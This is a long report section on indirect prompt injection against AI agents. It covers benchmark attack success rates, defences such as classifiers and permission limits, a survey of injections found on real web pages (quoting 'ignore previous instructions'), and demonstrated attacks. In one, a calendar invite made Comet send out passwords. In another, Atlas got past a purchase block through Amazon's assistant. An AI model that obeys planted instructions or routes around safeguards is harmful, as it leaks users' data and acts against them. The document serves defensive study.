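The damage depends on what the agent can access and do. If the pharmacist's assistant can only search the web, a hostile page can spoil its answer, for instance by making it omit the new warning. That could hurt a patient, but the attacker gains little. If the assistant can also open patient records and send email, the same page could make it send the records to a stranger.

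A model without an email tool can still leak private text if it can open web addresses. It can put the text into an address, and the request then delivers it to whoever runs the site.

Browser agents are especially exposed because the user is often logged in to a bank, a mailbox and an employer's systems. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, a protection called the same-origin policy. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites and expose it. The policy doesn't prevent this because it restricts websites' code, while the agent opens both pages with the user's own permission.

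One planted page can also reach every agent that reads it, so an attacker does not have to choose targets. A low success rate can still produce many victims if the page is popular.

### How researchers build and count attacks

An injection test has four parts: a task from an honest user, planted content, a goal for the attacker and a way to check whether the agent reached that goal. For example, researchers might ask an agent to summarise a folder of invoices, one of which contains an instruction to send the company's bank details to an outside address. They then check whether a simulated mail server receives those details. This is more reliable than having another model judge the agent's reply, because the agent might describe the attack without obeying it, or obey it and not say so.

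Researchers also have to make sure that the agent reads the planted content, because an agent that never opens an invoice containing hostile instructions will look secure. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a browser test limited to cases where the agent always views the attack. The resulting rate applies to cases where an agent has already opened a hostile page, which are a small share of all browsing.

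Attacks can be fixed or adaptive. A fixed set is easy to rerun and gives every model the same test, but a model can do well on old attacks and fail on new ones. In an adaptive test, people or software revise the attack after seeing how a model responds. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) tests 14 models with an adaptive attacker and changes one variable at a time, which makes it easier to tell what caused a difference in results.

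Attack success rates come in three units that are easy to confuse. In Opus 5's coding test, for example, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in total.

- **Per attack:** about 45 attempts succeeded, or 0.56%.
- **Per scenario:** at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%.
- **Within *k* attempts:** this is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in *k* tries. For *k* = 1 it is the per-attack rate, and for *k* = 200 it is the per-scenario rate in this test.

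Both percentages come from the same run of the same model, but one is almost 60 times the other. A per-scenario rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Opus 5's browser test allowed only ten attempts per scenario, so its per-scenario rate is not comparable with the coding test's.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

The best comparison across companies comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Anthropic and other developers. Competition participants looked for attacks that would make agents take irreversible harmful actions, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making payments. The 28 scenarios involved coding, screen control and other tools. The organisers removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across several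 models.

The results are in the Opus 5 system card. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards. Competitors' models ran on their developers' public services, which may include safeguards. The card does not identify who ran those tests.

| Model | Chance of at least one success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
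| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic helped build the benchmark and published the scores, so it had an interest in the outcome. But the missing safeguards, if anything, put Claude at a disadvantage, and small choices in the setup can't easily explain a gap as wide as 2.0% to 16.5%. The differences among the Claude models are less certain. With only 28 scenarios, 2.0% is about half a scenario, so the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could easily change with a different set.

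The results also depend on which attacks are used. Attacks that work on many models allow a fair comparison, but someone trying to hijack one product will look for weaknesses specific to it. Anthropic says the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable because that model was a target in the competition. The same reasoning suggests that people targeting Opus 5 would succeed more than 2.0% of the time.

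### Why fifteen attempts are not fifteen separate chances

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same chance and none depended on another, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ = 38%

The measured figure was 20.0%. The same calculation overestimates the result for every model with published figures for both one attempt and several attempts. In the table, the Opus 4.5 figures come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from a screen-control test in the model's February 2026 system card, as reported by SuperAlign, a personal website on AI security.

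| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much weaker than others. As an invented example, suppose attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeed 14.5% of the time in six of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 22. The average success rate for one attempt is still 3.1%. After 15 attempts, an attacker has a 90% chance of having broken each of the six weak scenarios, so the overall rate is 19.4%, close to the measured 20.0%. Other mixtures would fit as well, but this one shows how later attempts can add little because most of the weak scenarios have already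 been broken.

In Opus 5's screen-control test, about 15 of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, with 200 attempts in each.

Attacks can also resemble one another, so if one fails, its near copies will probably fail too. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Removing exact duplicates still leaves attacks that use the same trick in different words.

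The formula can underestimate the risk, though, because an attacker who learns from each failure can have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. Measuring the risk over 200 attempts therefore requires a test that makes all 200.

### The same model in different settings

Attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate in a coding test, according to SuperAlign. When the model controlled a computer through the screen without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. The two 200-attempt rates equal 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in the later screen-control test, so they are probably the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

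The later models' results also vary by setting. The next table gives Anthropic's results for four of these models, which reasoned before acting and ran without additional safeguards. The percentages are the share of attack attempts that succeeded, and the brackets give the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Model | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Screen control, 200 per scenario | Browser, 10 per scenario |
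|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |

Mythos 5 was one of the most robust models on the Gray Swan benchmark and in the coding test, but attacks against it in the browser succeeded 29.7% of the time. Sonnet 5 was the least robust Claude model on the Gray Swan benchmark but the most robust in the browser. A company that used Gray Swan scores to choose between the two for a browser agent would have picked Mythos 5, whose attack success rate in the browser was about 30 times that of Sonnet 5.

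The browser and coding tests differed in more than the tool, so these figures do not show that browsing is inherently riskier than coding. Professional red-teamers, people hired to test a system by attacking it, wrote the browser attacks. The coding test used an automated attacker that had practised on a previous set of models, and Anthropic then ran it against the new ones in the same scenarios. The coding test therefore measures how well attack methods developed on earlier models work on new ones, more than how well Opus 5 would resist an attacker that had practised on it.

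Reasoning before acting did not help consistently. It lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in the coding test, but in the browser the rate was higher with reasoning, at 31.5% compared with 17.8% without it.

The browser attacks reached the models through both screenshots and page text, and the screen-control test covers instructions that appear on a display. Neither set of published results separates attacks in images from attacks in text. To learn whether a product handles both equally well, a reviewer would have to plant the same instruction once as text and once as an image of that text, then compare how often each version succeeds. The comparison would matter most for products whose filters inspect only text.

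### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI reports separate success rates for direct and indirect attacks. In August 2026, direct attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded far more often, at 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. A model that resists hostile users therefore still needs to be tested with hostile documents.

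Luna did best of the three in OpenAI's indirect tests but worst on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts more than twice as often as against Sol. OpenAI's figures are averages over attempts in its own test environments. It also published them after the Gray Swan results and may have changed the models in between. A buyer could not tell from either test alone which of the three models was safest.

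The evidence for newer models is thinner. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol" but gives no percentage. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that OpenAI gave that figure in October, along with 99.99% for direct attacks. If the report is right and the test was the same, the indirect failure rate fell from 3.77% to 2.87%, a much smaller improvement than a move from 97% to 99.99% would be.

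Anthropic also describes its newest results mostly in words rather than numbers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. The summary adds a caveat about malicious instructions, so the results don't establish an improvement in every respect. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), says only that the model is more resistant than Opus 5.

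### Defences

Training against attacks probably explains much of the improvement in the browser test, where the success rate of attacks without added safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. But the two models differ in other ways, and Anthropic does not separate the causes. Zorz also describes a result in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. This is plausible if the extra examples mostly repeat one trick and the model learns to recognise only that trick.

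**Classifiers** are separate programs that look for signs of an attack. Anthropic uses probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. For Opus 4.8, probes cut the success rate of attempts by 70–76% in the coding test and by 28–40% in the screen-control test. They did not reduce the number of screen-control scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded (seven or nine of 14 without probes, eight or nine with them). A persistent attacker may therefore succeed in just as many scenarios even when a defence stops most attempts.

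In some products, users can also turn on auto mode, which combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In the browser test, auto mode reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, or from about 406 attempts to one. Anthropic attributes this partly to the two layers failing independently. If each layer missed 5% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only 0.25% would get through. But an attacker can look for an action that neither layer would flag, which makes the misses related.

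Every classifier also raises some false alarms. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 web pages in a week and a filter wrongly flags 1% of them. The filter then interrupts ten tasks, probably without the agent having met a real attack. In its injection results, Anthropic reports how many attacks auto mode let through but not how many legitimate actions it blocked, so readers cannot weigh the 0.08% against the false alarms. The false alarm rate can also be far higher than 1%, as it was for the filter that Nawal and colleagues placed on answers.

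Classifiers also use computing power. OpenAI runs a similar monitor, meant to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, on all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, and describes the computing power required as significant.

**Separating data from commands** is meant to address the underlying weakness. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes two Microsoft methods, spotlighting and FIDES. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it more easily, but it still relies on the model to respect the marks. FIDES uses software outside the model to track where information came from and restrict what an agent may do with it. This software can enforce a rule even if the injection has fooled the model. For example, it can refuse to send email to any address that came from a web page.

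That rule also makes an agent less useful. It would stop the agent from writing to a restaurant at the address on the restaurant's own website, which may be what the user wants. Loosening the rule gives attackers more opportunities, and someone has to decide in advance which sources to trust for which actions.

**Limited permissions** reduce what an injection can do, though they don't make it less likely to succeed. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, advises developers to assume an attacker will get past the model's defences and to restrict the model's tools and permissions accordingly. An agent that compares hotel prices does not need the user's mailbox, and it can run in a browser with no saved logins at little inconvenience to the user. An agent that manages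 the mailbox needs access to it, so the developer has to limit something else, such as whom the agent can write to.

**User confirmation** requires a person to approve an action, such as a payment, before the agent takes it. It can stop an attack that has got past every other defence, provided that the request shows the real recipient and amount and not the model's description of them. A model following injected instructions might describe a transfer to a stranger as a refund. Frequent requests make confirmation less effective, because someone who approves 50 harmless actions a day is unlikely to examine the next one closely. An agent that asks before every click also saves little work. The tests above ran without people, so they cannot measure how many hostile actions a tired user would approve.

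### Is the problem nearly solved?

With auto mode on, attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited this 0% success rate after the model's release, but the result is due at least as much to auto mode as to Opus 5. Without auto mode, attackers succeeded in 11 of the scenarios when Opus 5 reasoned first and 15 when it did not. Auto mode also reduced the success rate against Mythos 5 from 29.7% to 0%, and with it on, attackers succeeded only once against Opus 4.8.

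The browser test ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, where the probes are always on but auto mode is optional. Anthropic did not publish a browser figure for customers who leave auto mode off and have only the probes.

The true failure rate could also be above zero, even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. A product that failed in 1% of such scenarios would still pass all 129 about 27% of the time (0.99¹²⁹), and even a 2.3% failure rate would be compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. Anthropic also does not state whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks against auto mode, and revised attacks might find a way through that the existing ones missed.

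In the coding tests, Opus 4.6 had a 0% attack success rate in February 2026. By July, the card for Opus 5 listed 7.03% for the newer Opus 4.8, with 23 of 40 scenarios broken. The attacker had probably improved, and the scenarios may have changed as well. Either way, the earlier 0% did not mean that the company had solved prompt injection in coding.

Other tests are less favourable than Anthropic's. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, just as developers have an interest in low success rates. But one verified success disproves a claim of immunity, whatever the tester's motive.

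Some security organisations doubt that a complete solution to prompt injection is possible with current models. SuperAlign reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that developers may never fully solve the problem within the model itself, because current designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder. Around the same time, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* described the problem as "far from" solved, even though a strong attacker succeeded against the company's browser product only about 1% of the time. The security expert Bruce Schneier's blog quoted much better figures for Opus 5, but under a modest title, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

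The argument from design is strong, but it shows only that nobody can guarantee a model will resist attacks. Developers can still measure how often attacks succeed, and that rate could in principle become very low. Between two versions of Opus, the Gray Swan rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%, and the browser rate without safeguards fell by almost nine tenths. Progress has been uneven, however, and several leading models still had rates of 16% or more on the Gray Swan benchmark.

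How low the rate needs to be depends on what the agent can do. If 10,000 assistants each read one hostile page in a year, and 0.2% follow its instructions (the rate for a single Gray Swan attempt on Opus 5), the attack succeeds on 20 of them. Assistants that can only search the web would give 20 bad answers, some of which users may notice, while assistants that can each open a pharmacy's patient records and send email could cause 20 data breaches. Those pharmacies would have been safer with an assistant that couldn't open the records.

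## Hostile and unreliable content observed on the open web

Researchers and competition entrants wrote most of the attacks in those tests, and the organisers of the Gray Swan benchmark kept only the ones that worked. Other researchers have searched saved copies of the web and the pages that agents open for their users to learn what people plant on real websites and how often.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

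Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of Common Crawl's collection for October 2025. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers sorted the matches. More than half were harmless, for instance in tutorials about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

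That is about eight pages in a million, or one host in 87,000. The true figure is probably higher, because a list of phrases misses injections in images, unusual wording and most other languages.

Site operators had placed 81% of these injections themselves. Another 18% were in material that outsiders had supplied, such as job advertisements, and only 2% were in comments or forum posts, where a stranger can plant text on a site that readers trust.

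To study what the injections were for, the researchers added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The combined set has 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts, but far fewer people may have written them. One template, an instruction for a model to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely, appears on 1,018 of the hosts. Another, a request for a story, appears 1,463 times on two hosts.

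### Pranks, self-promotion and theft

The table shows the apparent purpose of the injections in the combined set. Some have more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Preventing reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
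| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source, business or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The most common injection template is a request for random numbers. Many of these injections look like pranks or protests against data collection, and the next two groups are openly defensive. For example, a site can spot automated applicants by putting an instruction in its form for any AI to include a certain word. An honest user can still be harmed if her assistant obeys an injection and returns nonsense or refuses to summarise the page.

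The promotional attempts are more likely to mislead someone who asks an assistant for advice. They include 1,040 that promote content or products, 542 that tell the model to cite a particular source, and 502 that demand positive reviews. The 13 attempts at theft mostly ask the model to reveal its standing instructions.

In April 2026, Google reported a similar mixture from its scans of Common Crawl. Some site owners wanted to change an assistant's tone as a joke, and others wanted to promote their business. One tried to trap AI readers on a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were crude, and Google thought most came from people running experiments or pranks. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could have started from a very small number.

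Some attempts are clearly criminal. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working review system. It also found pages designed to make agents send payments, a purpose that Khodayari and colleagues do not list separately.

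### How many could plausibly work

Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the full server response and a structured snapshot of the displayed page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest with plain text, at 3.9% overall and 8% for small models.

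The rate may be higher for plain text because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. The rates for HTML and full responses are lower partly because these longer forms often exceeded the amount of text a model could process. About a quarter of the runs with full responses ended in an error.

The test may also understate the effect of an injection that does reach the model. Just over half of the injections in the combined set were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. Only one of the four forms, the full response, includes headers, so some runs with the other three probably contained no injection. Many real products are likewise protected from header injections because they give the assistant only the page's text.

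At these rates, an assistant that read a million random pages from the collection would encounter about eight containing injections and would probably follow none. But agents do not read pages at random, and attackers will try to place pages where agents are likely to find them. Following an injection can mean only adding a joke to a summary, and the experiment did not test whether an agent would take a harmful action.

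### Real injections in four page views

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test from pages that a deployed browser agent had opened for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which sells a browser with a built-in agent. They began with about 1.1 million pages that automatic filters had flagged as suspicious. Three language models then voted twice on each page, and the researchers kept the 58,036 pages (5.3%) with at least four of the six votes. The 5.3% does not measure how common injections are, because the filters had already flagged every page.

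A language model rewrote the private parts of each page but left the injection unchanged. The researchers then made a second copy of each page without the injection. After further checks, 32,187 of these pairs remained. Adding 6,488 pairs from an earlier benchmark brought the total to 38,675. The pages in each pair differ only in the injection, so a detector cannot do well by learning which subjects or layouts attackers prefer.

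Each page comes as HTML, Markdown (lightly formatted text), an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The next table shows the share of injections that each of five detectors caught, calculated from its published accuracy and false alarm rate. The share of clean pages each detector wrongly flagged is in brackets.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
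| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% (1%) | 94% (7%) | 92% (6%) | 93% (6%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% (14%) | 97% (15%) | 96% (14%) | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% (4%) | 78% (4%) | 77% (5%) | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% (46%) | 88% (33%) | 90% (26%) | 83% (28%) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 95% (48%) | 72% (29%) | 90% (39%) | 25% (7%) |

GPT-5.4 nano caught 95% of the injections in HTML but only 25% in screenshots, although the content was the same. A company that tested this detector on HTML and then used it to protect an agent that works from screenshots would miss most attacks. GPT-6 Astra was consistent across the three text views, but it flagged about one clean page in seven.

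BrowseSafe-Guard, the researchers' own small detector, had the best balance. But it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, while the other models received only a written instruction, so its lead may shrink on attacks from other sources.

Even the detector's 1% false alarm rate (1.35% before rounding) could be a problem, because real injections are so rare. If a million pages contained eight injections, as in the Common Crawl search, the detector would raise about 13,500 false alarms to catch those eight. The false alarm rate may be lower on ordinary pages, since the clean pages in this test came from sites that had already looked suspicious.

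The test measures how well detectors recognise an injection in each view, but not how often each view exposes an agent to one, because the researchers made sure that every injection appeared in all four views, moving any that did not. On real pages, much injected text would never appear in a screenshot. Browsers do not display about 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, and site owners had hidden many of the rest with techniques such as tiny or colourless type.

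Moving the injections also makes it hard to compare where they appear. About three quarters of the benchmark's injections are in ordinary paragraphs, users' posts or shared documents. Some of this difference from the Common Crawl search is probably real, because a crawler cannot open private documents and email. Some shared documents may also contain ordinary prompts that people saved for later use, which a voting model could mistake for attacks.

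### The distance from benchmark attacks

Chen and colleagues tested how well the injections worked by giving seven agents 1,024 tasks. With their original wording, the injections achieved the attacker's goal on 0.49–4.00% of tasks. An automated attacker then revised each failed injection in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in total. The success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79–95% for the other five agents.

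Part of the increase comes from the extra attempts alone. Still, the low rates for the original injections are due more to how poorly they were written than to the strength of the agents. Most real injections are crude and not aimed at a particular model, and an attacker who can test and revise does far better. A benchmark of selected attacks therefore overstates the threat an agent is likely to meet today, but testing only on real injections would miss much of what a determined attacker could do.

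Models also sometimes followed attacks that they could recognise. In about 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged the page when asked to look for attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, but in the other experiment the original injections reached their goal on only 2% of its tasks. Neither figure can be used in place of the other, because the experiments used different sets of tasks and different measures. For the 20%, another model judged whether the response followed the injection, while the 2% required a check that the attacker's goal had been met.

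### Pages that mislead without giving orders

A false web page can spoil an answer even if it contains no instructions. Such pages differ from the honest but outdated pages discussed earlier, which were once correct. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured how often assistants rely on unreliable sites. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, local issues and the war in Ukraine. They asked about each claim in six ways, half as a sceptic and half as someone who believed it, with web search always on.

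The researchers used existing ratings of about 8,000 websites and left unrated sites out of the percentages in the second column.

| Assistant | Citations to non-credible sites | Conversations citing a disinformation site | Average sources per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 2.3% | 14% | 14 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 2.0% | 15% | 20 |
| Qwen Chat | 1.1% | 4% | 8 |
| Perplexity | 0.7% | 3.5% | 6 |

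The risk of citing an unreliable site looks small per citation but larger per conversation, because one answer can cite 20 sources. Users are more likely to care about the risk per conversation. But an answer can cite an unreliable site to reject its claim, and such sites supported only 0.1–1.4% of the factual statements that the researchers checked.

Some answers were worse than the averages suggest. In Qwen Chat responses that cited a non-credible site, such sites supported about 60% of the factual statements. GPT-4o did worst on the war in Ukraine, where 4.6% of its rated citations were to non-credible sites. When the user posed as a believer, GPT-4o's overall rate rose from 1.8% to 2.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

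The choice of claims probably made the task easier, because fact-checkers had already written about all of them. Fact-checking sites supplied 16–35% of the assistants' citations. For a new rumour that only unreliable sites have covered, a search can return only unreliable sources.

### Sites that publish falsehoods for assistants to find

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open language model, describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. Investigators concluded that the network apparently aimed mainly to get its claims into AI training data, since it did little to attract human readers. A 2025 audit by Sadeghi and Blachez found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses.

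The credibility study suggests a much smaller effect. Its 20 claims about the war all came from Russian disinformation campaigns, but only 1.5–4.6% of the assistants' rated citations on that topic were to non-credible sites. In answers about the war, the four assistants together cited disinformation sites about 130 times, and roughly three quarters of those citations were to outlets tied to Russian propaganda, such as News Pravda.

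The two results measure different things, so both can be right. An assistant can repeat a falsehood from its training data without citing a source, and it can cite a propaganda site while debunking the site's claims. Some of the claims may also have had more reliable coverage than others. Neither result shows that the network caused a particular answer, since the same falsehood often appears elsewhere. The evidence supports concern about obscure or recent claims more than a general fear that such networks control what assistants say.

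The developers of TildeOpen removed sites under European Union sanctions from their training data and filtered the remaining Russian text by topic. Such filtering can keep a model from learning false claims, but it does not stop a search tool from fetching them later, so a product with web search needs a separate filter on its results.

### Flaws that forced a fix

The clearest case of a working product that had to be repaired because of a flaw is Perplexity's browser, Comet. According to TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked*, the security company Zenity showed that a calendar invitation could carry hidden instructions. If the user accepted the invitation and later asked Comet to summarise it, the agent could search the user's computer for passwords and send them to the attacker, while the user would see only the expected summary.

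Perplexity added a fixed rule to the browser that stops the agent from opening files on the user's computer, whatever instructions it receives. The user can still open them. This repair did not depend on the model learning to recognise such invitations.

Zenity also demonstrated an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser, described in Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. A web page made the agent message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts, inviting them to sign up for the newsletter that had started the attack. In another test, OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent from completing a purchase on Amazon, but the agent got Amazon's shopping assistant to complete it. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year.

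Both were demonstrations by researchers, who reported the flaws to the companies. They show that the attacks were possible in products people were using, but not that criminals had used them. The scam page that Unit 42 found had a real criminal purpose, but it is not known to have succeeded.

A search of the public web would not have found the Comet attack, because a calendar invitation goes to one person and never appears on a website. It would also miss a site that shows hostile text only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. Nor would it find injections that have since disappeared, and by January 2026, about a third of those that Khodayari and colleagues had found in the visible or hidden parts of web pages were gone or no longer appeared.

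Losses are even harder to count, because a victim may never connect a leaked password with a summary she requested weeks earlier. The companies that run browser agents can detect losses more easily, because they can record both the page an agent read and what it did next. Perplexity's data shows that such records exist, but the paper does not give the total number of pages its agent opened, so outsiders cannot calculate how often users encountered an attack.

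## What safety reviews cover: developers' reports and official rules

A safety review describes the tested configuration, which may differ from the one customers use. Developers publish most of their reviews as system cards, which report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A single card can cover several configurations of one model.

In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that, unless otherwise stated, the results come from the final version of the model and include safeguards. But it tested AI research skills on an earlier version. For biology, it tested several versions, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score. It also says that production safeguards were off in a hacking test, "as elsewhere in this card". The first statement may refer to what the model learned in training and the later one to the filters around it, but the card doesn't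 make this clear.

Testing a model without safeguards makes sense for learning what an attacker could do after getting past them, but the results can differ greatly from what a customer will get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests designed to provoke mistakes in simulated workplaces. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% when OpenAI added the instructions that tell users' agents by default when to ask for approval. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

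A model's responses also depend on the customer's access level. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a software flaw is real. With the access that OpenAI gives to vetted security staff, it completed 92%.

Monitoring depends on how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI's safety summary describes monitoring of all tool use by Astra for outside customers, but the full card makes an exception for Chat Completions, a programming interface on which the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On a newer interface, the monitor can send an alert about some requests but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

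### The first reviews of products that browse

OpenAI began to review browsing products separately in 2025. It published a system card for its browser agent, Operator, in January and one for deep research in February. Deep research used a version of the o3 model that OpenAI had trained to search the web and write long reports. Its card covered risks that a model without web access hardly poses, such as following hostile instructions in web pages and gathering someone's personal details from many sites. OpenAI published this card about three weeks after it released deep research to its highest-paying subscribers.

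OpenAI published the system card for ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The product combined deep research with a command line, links to accounts such as email, and a browser the model could click in. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as its first product with High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

OpenAI also introduced tests of harmful requests that combine text and images, and it still uses them. Astra's answers were generally safer than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and its one lower score, on hateful content, could be due to chance. These tests include images, which the refusal experiments did not, but they don't compare the same request with and without an image.

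### Which tests include the web, files or images

The newer cards mix tests with and without web access, sometimes within the same area of risk.

| Test | Model | Web access | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Python, 5,000 examples with answers |
| The same task in Anthropic's version | Claude Opus 5 | No | A graphics processor, no answers for the test sequences |
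| Finding unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Source code, up to 64 helper agents |
| Challenges from the security lab Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | No | Isolated test systems |
| ExploitGym, on known software flaws | GPT-6 Astra | No | Source code, a description of the flaw |
| Improving a small language model | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Saved datasets, five hours on one graphics processor |
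| Virology troubleshooting | Both | Not stated | Images with some questions |

The tests in the first two rows look similar. OpenAI and Anthropic both worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, and used shells of a harmless virus that carries treatments into cells. Astra scored 0.528 on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking, below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.600. Opus 5 exceeded Anthropic's benchmark.

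This doesn't mean that Opus 5 is better at the task, because Anthropic used a different measure and set its benchmark at the score of ESM-2, a freely available protein model, used in the simplest way. In OpenAI's version, a simple ESM-2 method scored only 0.288, so Astra would have easily beaten a benchmark of that kind, though it also had thousands of solved examples to learn from. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with no protein model, with ESM-2, and with data for training its own. This comparison helps show how tools affect the results, but none of the versions included web access.

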